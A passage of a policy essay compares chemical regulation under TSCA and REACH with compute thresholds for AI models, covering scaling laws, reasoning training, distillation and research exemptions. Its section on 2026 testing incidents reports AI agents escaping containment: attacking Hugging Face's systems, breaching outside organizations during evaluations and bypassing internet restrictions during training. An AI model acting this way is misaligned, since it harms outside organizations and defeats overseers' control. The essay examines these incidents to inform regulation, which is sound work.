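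A yearly cap doesn't account for any of this, so EPA has to deal with persistence separately. Since January 2025, certain persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals have been ineligible for both the LVE and LoREX. EPA aimed this rule at PBT chemicals that it expects to enter the environment and that could lead to unreasonable exposures of people or wildlife. The proposal followed EPA's 1999 policy on PBT chemicals.

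A PBT chemical can therefore still qualify if the company keeps it contained. This is consistent with the formula, in which zero release gives zero stock. But containment has to work every year, because a single large spill of a chemical with a half-life of 50 years would remain in the environment after the exemption ended and perhaps after the company closed.

### Why EPA excluded PFAS as a class

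EPA went further with PFAS, many of which hardly break down, and made the whole family ineligible for LVEs whatever the volume or expected release. By then, companies had obtained LVEs for roughly 600 PFAS. From 2021 on, EPA refused all eight new LVE notices for PFAS that it reviewed. Companies had also withdrawn 56 existing exemptions by April 2024. The formal exclusion took effect on 17 January 2025. A company that wants to make a new PFAS must now normally file a full premanufacture notice (PMN), even for a few kilograms a year.

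Industry groups objected to treating PFAS as a single class. The family includes substances with very different structures and uses, and one being toxic does not show that another is. On this view, EPA should have kept judging each notice on its merits, as it does for other chemicals.

EPA replied that 30 days are too short to settle the questions that PFAS raise. It had not found that every PFAS poses an unreasonable risk, and a company can still get a new PFAS approved through a PMN. The 90-day PMN review is more detailed, and EPA expects it to produce better-informed decisions about how hazardous a PFAS is.

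The industry argument is right about toxicity but weaker when applied to the LVE. Because EPA cannot order tests in an LVE review, it relies partly on the volume cap to keep exposure low. The cap limits exposure much less effectively for a chemical that lasts for decades, whether or not the chemical is toxic. EPA also lost little by excluding PFAS as a class if it was going to refuse nearly every notice anyway, though eight refusals are too few to show that no PFAS could have qualified.

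The change appears to cost little. EPA estimated that the entire 2024 rule, which also changed many other procedures, would add about $203,000 a year to industry's costs, cut its paperwork by about 4,500 hours, and save the agency about $1.1 million. These figures don't isolate the PFAS exclusion. They may also omit a loss that is harder to estimate, when a company abandons a useful product because a full review takes too long.

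Campaigners complained that the rule did too little, because it stopped new exemptions but left the old ones in force. The 56 withdrawals are less than a tenth of the roughly 600 PFAS that had exemptions. The remaining holders can keep making these chemicals, up to the yearly volumes EPA approved, unless they give up their exemptions or EPA revokes them. EPA approved these exemptions after a short review that it now considers inadequate for new PFAS.

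## How well training compute predicts capability

Production volume was a modest predictor of exposure. Training compute is connected to harm less directly, through three links. More compute has to lower a model's prediction error, lower error has to bring particular abilities, and people or the model have to be able to use those abilities to do damage. Weakness in each link reduces the overall correlation. If each link hypothetically had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and harm would be only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

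### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on a model's size and on the amount of text it learns from. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In some experiments the researchers fixed the size and varied the amount of text. In others they fixed the compute at one of nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied how they divided it between size and text. They then fitted this formula to the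 results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters (P in the formula for training compute), and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
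- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The larger a and b are, the faster the extra loss shrinks.

The first published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The corrected formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

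The table applies the corrected formula to models with 20 tokens per parameter. Avoidable loss is the part above E.

| Training compute | Loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.88 | 0.06 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern because 10^25 FLOP is more than 3,000 times the largest of the nine fixed compute levels tested, and developers have changed their data and model designs since 2022.

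Two models trained with the same compute can also have different losses. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a model that balanced parameters and tokens as Chinchilla did could have matched Gopher with about 43% of the compute.

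Many developers now train small models on far more than the ideal 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The 70-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the EU threshold was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. By the formula, a model trained at the ideal ratio could reach the same loss with roughly 40% less compute.

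These differences are small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds. Compute predicts loss well as long as developers use similar data and methods.

### From prediction error to particular abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one subject can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to make a certain poison. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 10 to 0, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0001.

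Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly because many tasks count as a success only if every step is right. For a task with 20 steps, steady progress on each step looks like this:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Heim and Koessler suggest that a measure of partial progress might predict some of these jumps, but say that finding the right measure is difficult. A regulator would need to find that measure before the ability appeared.

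Models with similar loss can differ considerably in ability. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, but it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022 without using more compute than Gopher.

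Compute predicts capability better when the models are trained in similar ways. Over about eight months in 2024, Meta released eight Llama 3 text models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a trend to these models' compute and benchmark scores, then extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The post reports that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

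This is evidence that more compute still raised scores in early 2025. But the trend rests on eight models from one company, and the post compared it with scores that were already public, which is easier than forecasting. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that predictability also varies by ability. Code generation has improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have improved erratically. A regulator can therefore use compute to roughly estimate a model's overall capability, but not to predict when it will gain a specific dangerous ability.

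### From abilities to harm

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. This is a reason to examine the largest models before anyone knows what they can do, but it doesn't show how much harm will follow.

The same ability, such as finding flaws in software, can help both attackers and defenders. Better models may also make fewer mistakes, but people may rely on them more, so each mistake matters more. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger.

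For some harms, capability hardly seems to matter. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text with Chinchilla and compared their toxicity with that of text from Gopher. The average scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference, although Chinchilla was clearly the more capable model. Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text, so the relationship may depend on the models and the measure.

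Hooker also points out that two models with the same compute get the same rating even if only one has had safety training. Her best example of a poor match between compute and danger is xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences. Its training compute was about six times the threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order, but it did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models.

This last link is the weakest, though that matters less if exceeding the threshold only leads to tests.

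### How algorithmic efficiency moves the target

Researchers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Even if compute predicted capability perfectly in one year, the same amount would produce a more capable model the next. The faster this happens, the sooner models below a fixed threshold will be as capable as those it was set to cover.

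One estimate puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 3 times a year, and another puts it at about 6 times. For catch-up, which means matching something a leading model can already do, estimates run from 16 to 60 times a year. Catch-up is probably easier because followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years for what once took 10^25 FLOP is 10^25 / g^t:

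| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times (catch-up) | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60 times (catch-up) | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from two years earlier with about a ninth of the compute. If it falls by a factor of 6, a thirty-sixth would be enough. At either catch-up rate, the figure after two years is below even 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rough indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that has only just caught up with an older one may no longer be near the frontier, but any capabilities that were dangerous two years earlier may still be dangerous unless people have since found defenses.

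The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and for every ability, which is unlikely. Efficiency may improve quickly in mathematics, for instance, where a program can check answers, and slowly in fields where answers are hard to check.

Effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods by multiplying a model's actual compute by the efficiency gained since some reference model. A model that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP with methods nine times as efficient as the reference model's would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this measure yet. Researchers disagree about which kind of performance to base it on, and a developer can't calculate it reliably until it has trained the model.

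### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Scaling laws like those of Hoffmann and colleagues describe only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Afterwards, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Since about September 2024, developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

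The gains have been large for the compute involved. An article by the research organization Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question.

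R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better-documented case. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The base model uses about 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so pre-training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added about a fifth, bringing the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25.

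Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. The estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark. If it is right, a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 10% of reasoning training could match a model trained without these techniques on 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The first model would use 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, about half the EU threshold, and the second would use five times the threshold.

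Including this later training in the total does not solve the problem, because a simple sum treats every operation as equally useful, but including it matters more as its share grows. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. That pace could not last long, because it would soon require companies to multiply their entire training budgets.

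### Computation at run time

Users can also improve a trained model's results by spending more compute on each answer, which leaves its training compute unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and someone can recognize a correct answer, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of solving it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as models above it if it is given more computation when it runs. The gains may plateau, and if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual amount, most of it might be wasted. But the essay also reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, in which gains did not plateau over a 10,000-fold increase.

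Counting run-time compute would make the threshold depend on how people use a model, which the developer can't know before release. Unlike training, run-time compute also has to be paid for again with every answer. High cost may keep casual users from getting the strongest results, but it would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded group trying to solve one hard problem.

Tools also make models more capable without extra training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that gives Anthropic's Claude models programming tools and makes them much better at writing software. The company that adds the tools may not be the one that trained the model.

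### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single next token in ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI.

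Developers can also have a strong model write training text for a weaker one. Generating this text for phi-4, a small language model, took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training. Unlike the 2023 executive order, the EU counts compute used to generate such text. But Epoch AI says policies typically leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, which largely determines what the weaker one can learn.

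A teacher model still has to be trained before students can copy it. If training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to notify the European Commission and test it before then, at least if the developer sells it in the EU. A threshold is therefore better for detecting a dangerous ability when it first appears than for tracking its spread. The delay between the two may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, on open models that can run on a personal computer.

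### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Had GPT-5 continued the pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

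Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more from each extra dollar spent on reasoning training than from each extra dollar spent on pre-training. In its hypothetical example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

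The comparison covers only the final training run. Total spending on research computing probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop even though it took less to train.

GPT-5 was one of several exceptions. Although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat the best models from competing companies.

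When compute ranks two models wrongly, the error matters to a regulator only if it puts one of them on the wrong side of a threshold. Heim and Koessler report estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so if GPT-4.5 took ten times as much, it exceeded 10^26. GPT-5 may have taken more or less than 10^26. A rule with that threshold might therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the later and better model.

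### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker concluded in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence came from small models that beat larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributed such gains to better data and methods, and warned that techniques applied after training would further weaken the link between training compute and capability. She also objected that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

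Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, so the size comparisons are weaker evidence against compute as a predictor of capability than they seem. The leaderboard is better evidence of progress over time, though developers can also raise their scores by training on material that resembles the test.

Heim and Koessler replied in August 2024 that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they wanted to use only as a first filter. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Techniques applied after pre-training might improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, a range from a 2023 study that Hooker also cited. But they thought such techniques were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. They recommended counting only pre-training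 compute, since later training usually added only about 1%.

The first reasoning models appeared about a month later. Hooker has been more right than Heim and Koessler about the importance of what happens after pre-training. Their advice to leave later training out of the count looks poor now that this training has reached a fifth of pre-training compute in one model and may have passed that in others. Their estimate of its value has held up better, since Epoch AI's tenfold saving falls within their range. But they seem to have underestimated how unevenly companies would apply the new methods. If every model had gained equally, the ranking by compute would have stayed much the same. OpenAI found it easier to apply the methods to a smaller model, and GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5.

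Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, suggested a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need, so that governments would test the next generation of models for dangerous abilities. In practice, such a threshold might have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, depending on where a government had set it. The article anticipated this problem and suggested also covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold.

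A filter based on compute may still be useful. Reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model, and Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. Hooker's argument is much stronger against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe than against such a filter.

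It is hard to say whether the ranking by compute has recovered since GPT-5. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other leading closed models of 2026. Developers have to give the European Commission an estimate for any model above 10^25 FLOP that they offer in the EU, so the Commission may be able to check the ranking even though outside researchers cannot.

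## Research exemptions and unreleased AI models

A company can train a model without selling it and use it only for research or its own work. Chemical companies have always had unsold products like this. TSCA and REACH impose few requirements on a company while a chemical exists only for research, because few people come into contact with it.

### Research under TSCA

Before the company with the coating additive could apply for a low-volume exemption, its chemists had to make and test some of it. Section 5(h)(3) of TSCA allowed them to do this without a premanufacture notice. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a company doesn't have to apply for the research exemption, but it bears the burden of proving that it qualifies.

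EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024) sets three main conditions. The company may make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research. A technically qualified individual must use it or directly supervise the people who do. The company must also warn everyone who works with the chemical of any health risk it has reason to suspect.

The rule sets no numerical limit on "small quantities", defining them as quantities no greater than the research reasonably needs. EPA's final rule (Federal Register, 1986) explains that no single limit would suit the variety of research in the industry, and everyone who commented on the point agreed. EPA's *New Chemical Information Bulletin* (1986) gives three amounts that might all count as small: 1 pound of a dye additive from a laboratory, 500 pounds of a resin for performance tests, and 80,000 barrels of crude shale oil from a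 pilot plant. The oil weighs more than 11,000 tonnes, over a thousand times the yearly limit for an LVE.

The rules set a threshold of 100 kg a year, but only for record-keeping. According to FindLaw's copy of the provision, a company that makes more than this must record what the chemical is, how much it made and what it did with it, and keep the records for five years.

The supervisor needs enough education, training or experience to understand and minimize the risks, but doesn't need a professional certificate and doesn't have to be in the room. The company bases its warnings on information it already has, such as reports of bad reactions, information from suppliers and test data, and doesn't have to run new tests. A laboratory can skip this review if its staff take the precautions suited to chemicals of unknown toxicity and pass the chemical only to similar laboratories. EPA doesn't allow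 this at pilot plants, because they handle larger amounts and their workers may have weaker protection.

The research exemption also covers work outside the laboratory. A company may try out the additive in a full-scale production run or sell it to other researchers. It may also ask a panel of consumers to test a product's performance, if it protects them as well as it would protect laboratory workers. It can't distribute the additive to consumers generally, except in finished articles. For example, a carmaker that tests a new pigment on real cars can sell the painted cars to consumers, but not the paint itself.

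A company that wants to test whether customers will buy a chemical, rather than how the chemical performs, needs EPA's permission. It must tell EPA how much it will distribute, to how many customers and for how long. EPA has 45 days to decide and may approve the test only if it finds no unreasonable risk.

Research with no commercial purpose, such as most university science, falls outside these rules altogether. Companies can't avoid the rules by paying a university to develop their products. The distinction depends on the purpose of the research, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. When EPA planned rules for genetically modified microorganisms, commenters objected that the risks of industrial and academic research were not really different, as EPA (1994) acknowledged.

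### Research under REACH

One of REACH's two research exemptions covers scientific research below 1 tonne a year, according to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017). Nobody has to register a substance at that volume anyway, so the exemption helps by freeing researchers from authorisation and restriction. For instance, a laboratory can use a carcinogen that the Commission has otherwise banned to learn how to detect it in drinking water. The work must take place under controlled conditions, according to *Guidance on PPORD* (2013).

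The other exemption is for product and process orientated research and development (PPORD), such as scaling up production or trying out new uses. Article 9 of REACH, *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), gives a company a five-year exemption from registering a substance if it does this research alone or with customers it has listed, and makes or imports no more than the research requires. As in the US, there is no numerical limit on the quantity. The research can include full-scale production, according to the trade magazine Cosmetics & Toiletries.

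The EU requires more of the company, which has to notify ECHA and can normally start two weeks later. ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) explains that ECHA may ask for more information and impose conditions. Under Article 9, ECHA can require that only staff of the company and its listed customers handle the substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, and that the company collect what is left over for disposal. It can also require that the substance never reach the public, even inside a finished article, which would rule out the painted cars.

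A company that needs more than five years must submit a research program to justify the extension, according to ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022). Article 9 allows up to five more years, or ten if the substance is only for developing medicines or the company doesn't place it on the market.

### Containment in place of quantity

Under both laws, a company may work with a chemical before anyone knows how toxic it is. This is reasonable if exposure is close to zero. Small quantities, trained handlers and closed equipment all help keep exposure low. The shale oil example suggests that the handlers and equipment matter more than the quantity, since 11,000 tonnes of a chemical could expose many people if it escaped.

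When EPA wrote its rules for microorganisms, it had to treat quantity and containment as separate issues. It reasoned in 1994 that a chemical that escapes from an experiment only becomes more dilute, whereas a few escaped microbes can multiply, spread and pass their traits to others. A limit on the starting amount would therefore provide little protection.

EPA solved this by redefining "small quantities" for microorganisms as whatever a researcher handles in compliance with a containment rule, according to the definitions reproduced in J. J. Keller (2022). Researchers may not intentionally test the organism outside a building or vessel designed to contain it. The containment rule, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires the researcher to consider how the organism might survive outside and how it might leave, including in waste, on cleaning staff or on insects and rodents. A second official at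 the institution must approve the controls before the test starts. EPA can ask for the records and order changes, and an institution that ignores such an order loses the exemption.

Like a microbe, an AI model can multiply, which is the property that mattered to EPA. One copy can become thousands at little cost, so the number of copies at the start of a test is a poor indicator of how many there could be later.

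### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act has several exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer makes and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

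Under Article 52, a developer may have to notify the Commission about a model exceeding 10^25 FLOP before training starts, even though the provisions above, read alone, seem to postpone every duty until release. The two rules are consistent if the developer intends to sell the model. It then has to give notice early, although much of its work before release is research.

The position is less clear for a company that trains a model and never sells it. The notification duty falls on "providers", and Article 3 defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. According to Recital 97 in the preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant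 duties. A recital can guide how courts read a law, but it can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. The Commission and a company with a powerful internal model could therefore disagree about whether the company has to notify.

Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model only to help its engineers write software for its next model. The model is above the EU threshold, but it has no customers and the company may not plan to release it, so this use looks much like internal research. The argument for an exemption is much weaker if the same engineers use the model to run a service that the company sells.

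### Internal use under the state laws

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for research, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. But some duties depend on release. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company may never have a public report. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

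The law has separate rules for internal use, but they apply only to large developers. These developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large have neither duty, even if they rely on their models just as heavily.

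Incident reporting also covers unreleased models, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. A model that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody might not meet either condition.

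The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. This resembles TSCA's exclusion of non-commercial research and has the same weakness, because building a model at a university does not make it safer.

### The largest quantity comes first

A chemical company usually makes a little of a substance for research and much more for sale. It might make 1 kg of the coating additive in the laboratory, 200 kg in a pilot plant and then 2,000 kg every year. An AI company, by contrast, uses most of a model's training compute before the model has any customers. The 405-billion-parameter model takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that total may barely change after release, even if hundreds of millions of people use the model.

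Copying the TSCA research exemption into AI law would exempt almost every frontier training run. EPA defines a small quantity as whatever the research reasonably needs, and a developer could show that its experiment needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A numerical limit would exempt small experiments and regulate the largest ones, but the compute thresholds already do this.

Making more of a toxic chemical raises exposure but leaves its hazard unchanged. Training a model with more compute tends to increase its hazard, because the model gains abilities as training proceeds, but exposure stays low as long as the model can't reach anyone outside. An exemption for unreleased models therefore depends even more on containment than the one for chemicals does.

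### The testing incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI companies can't assume their models will stay contained. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, probably attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reached this conclusion on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack.

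On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

On 20 September, an agent at OpenAI got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot during training rather than an evaluation, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run.

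These cases don't show how often containment fails, because nobody has published the number of tests that stayed contained, and other failures may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Cybersecurity evaluations are also unusually risky, because testers instruct the model to attack something, while a model in an ordinary test has less reason to look for a way into other systems. But two companies with more money and expertise than most each had more than one containment failure within a few months. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

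A laboratory worker knows about the chemical experiment and gets a warning if the employer suspects a health risk, whereas Hugging Face, one of the organizations that the models broke into, had no such warning.

### Whether to exempt AI research

One argument for an exemption is that it would protect research, including research on safety. A developer has to build a model before testing it, so requiring proof of safety before development would prevent the tests that could provide that proof. Congress had a similar concern about chemicals and wrote in TSCA that EPA should not "impede unduly" technological innovation. Supporters can also argue that an unreleased model has few users and that paperwork would burden universities and small companies most.

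Compute thresholds already exempt small laboratories, which weakens the argument for a research exemption on their behalf. A university project that uses 10^22 FLOP is at one-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and one ten-thousandth of California's threshold. An additional research exemption would mainly help companies that can afford the largest training runs. It might also matter to a small, well-funded startup or a public laboratory with a very large computer, but there are few of these.

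The argument for regulating models during development is that some harms can occur before release. Someone might steal a model, an agent might escape from a test, or a company might give a model control of important internal systems before testing it properly. If duties began only at release, regulators would learn about such a model after the most dangerous part of its development, or never if the company didn't release it.

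EPA's rules for microorganisms suggest a compromise. Research on a model would need no prior approval if developers kept the model inside a system designed to contain it, had a second official approve the controls, and kept records that a regulator could inspect. EPA requires researchers to get approval before releasing microbes outdoors, and AI developers could likewise need approval for tests that give a powerful model access to real outside systems. These requirements would not apply to models below the compute threshold.

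The compromise would still leave much to the developer's judgment. EPA decided to rely on the researcher's choice of controls rather than routinely review the records, partly because many research institutions already had biosafety committees and established standards for containing microbes. AI companies have less experience, and some of their controls failed in 2026. A regulator that adopted the microbe rules for AI would probably have to inspect more often than EPA planned, at least until developers had a better record of containing their models.

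## How quantities are counted and limits revised

To know whether it exceeds a threshold, a company has to know what to count. Under REACH, each company counts its own tonnes. EPA considers all the exempt makers of a chemical together, and under AI laws, developers add up the compute that goes into a single model. Regulators also need a way to change the thresholds, especially for AI, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability.

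### Five makers at 9 tonnes

The REACH bands apply to the quantity "per manufacturer or importer" (REACH Online, *Information to be submitted depending on tonnage*). Suppose five companies each make 9 tonnes a year of the same coating additive. Each falls in the 1-to-10-tonne band, so none has to commission a 28-day repeated-dose study or write a chemical safety report, even though 45 tonnes a year reach the market. A single company that made all 45 tonnes would have to do both, though the exposure would be the same if customers used the additive in the same way.

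Counting per company is convenient because a company knows its own output but usually not its competitors', but ECHA receives all five registrations and already adds up tonnage by substance for its statistics. Counting per company also keeps the cost of data in proportion to each company's sales, but the five companies share data, so each could pay a fifth of the cost of one study.

A US low-volume exemption (LVE) also belongs to one company, but under the rule on eCFR, EPA may approve another LVE for the same chemical only if it finds no unreasonable risk at the higher combined volume. If the five companies applied in the US and each bound itself to 9,000 kg a year, EPA would assess the first application at 9,000 kg and the fifth at 45,000 kg. It could refuse the fifth company even if that company's plans were no riskier than the first one's.

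A company could block competitors by holding an exemption it doesn't use, because EPA can refuse a newcomer over combined exposure. If that is EPA's only reason for refusing, it writes to the first holder, which has 21 days to certify that it has started production or will start within a year of the end of its own review period. Otherwise the first holder must give up the exemption.

### Lowering tonnage after a draft decision

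When ECHA finds that studies are missing from a registration, it sends the company a draft decision listing them. A company registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes might then move down to the 10-to-100-tonne band, where it no longer needs the longer animal studies of Annex IX. In 2019 ECHA announced that it would ignore such changes once it had sent the draft, according to Steptoe's *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*.

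ECHA's Board of Appeal, which hears challenges to the agency's decisions, rejected that policy in November 2021. The case concerned the only two registrants of a zinc compound, both of which had moved down a band after receiving the draft. According to ECHA's *Summary of the Decision of 9 November 2021* (2021), the purpose of a check is to find the data missing when ECHA makes its final decision, so ECHA had to consider the new tonnage. It also had to ensure that companies tested on vertebrates only as a last resort. ECHA could disregard a change only if it was an abuse of procedure, meaning the company had made it mainly because of the draft and not for industrial or commercial reasons.

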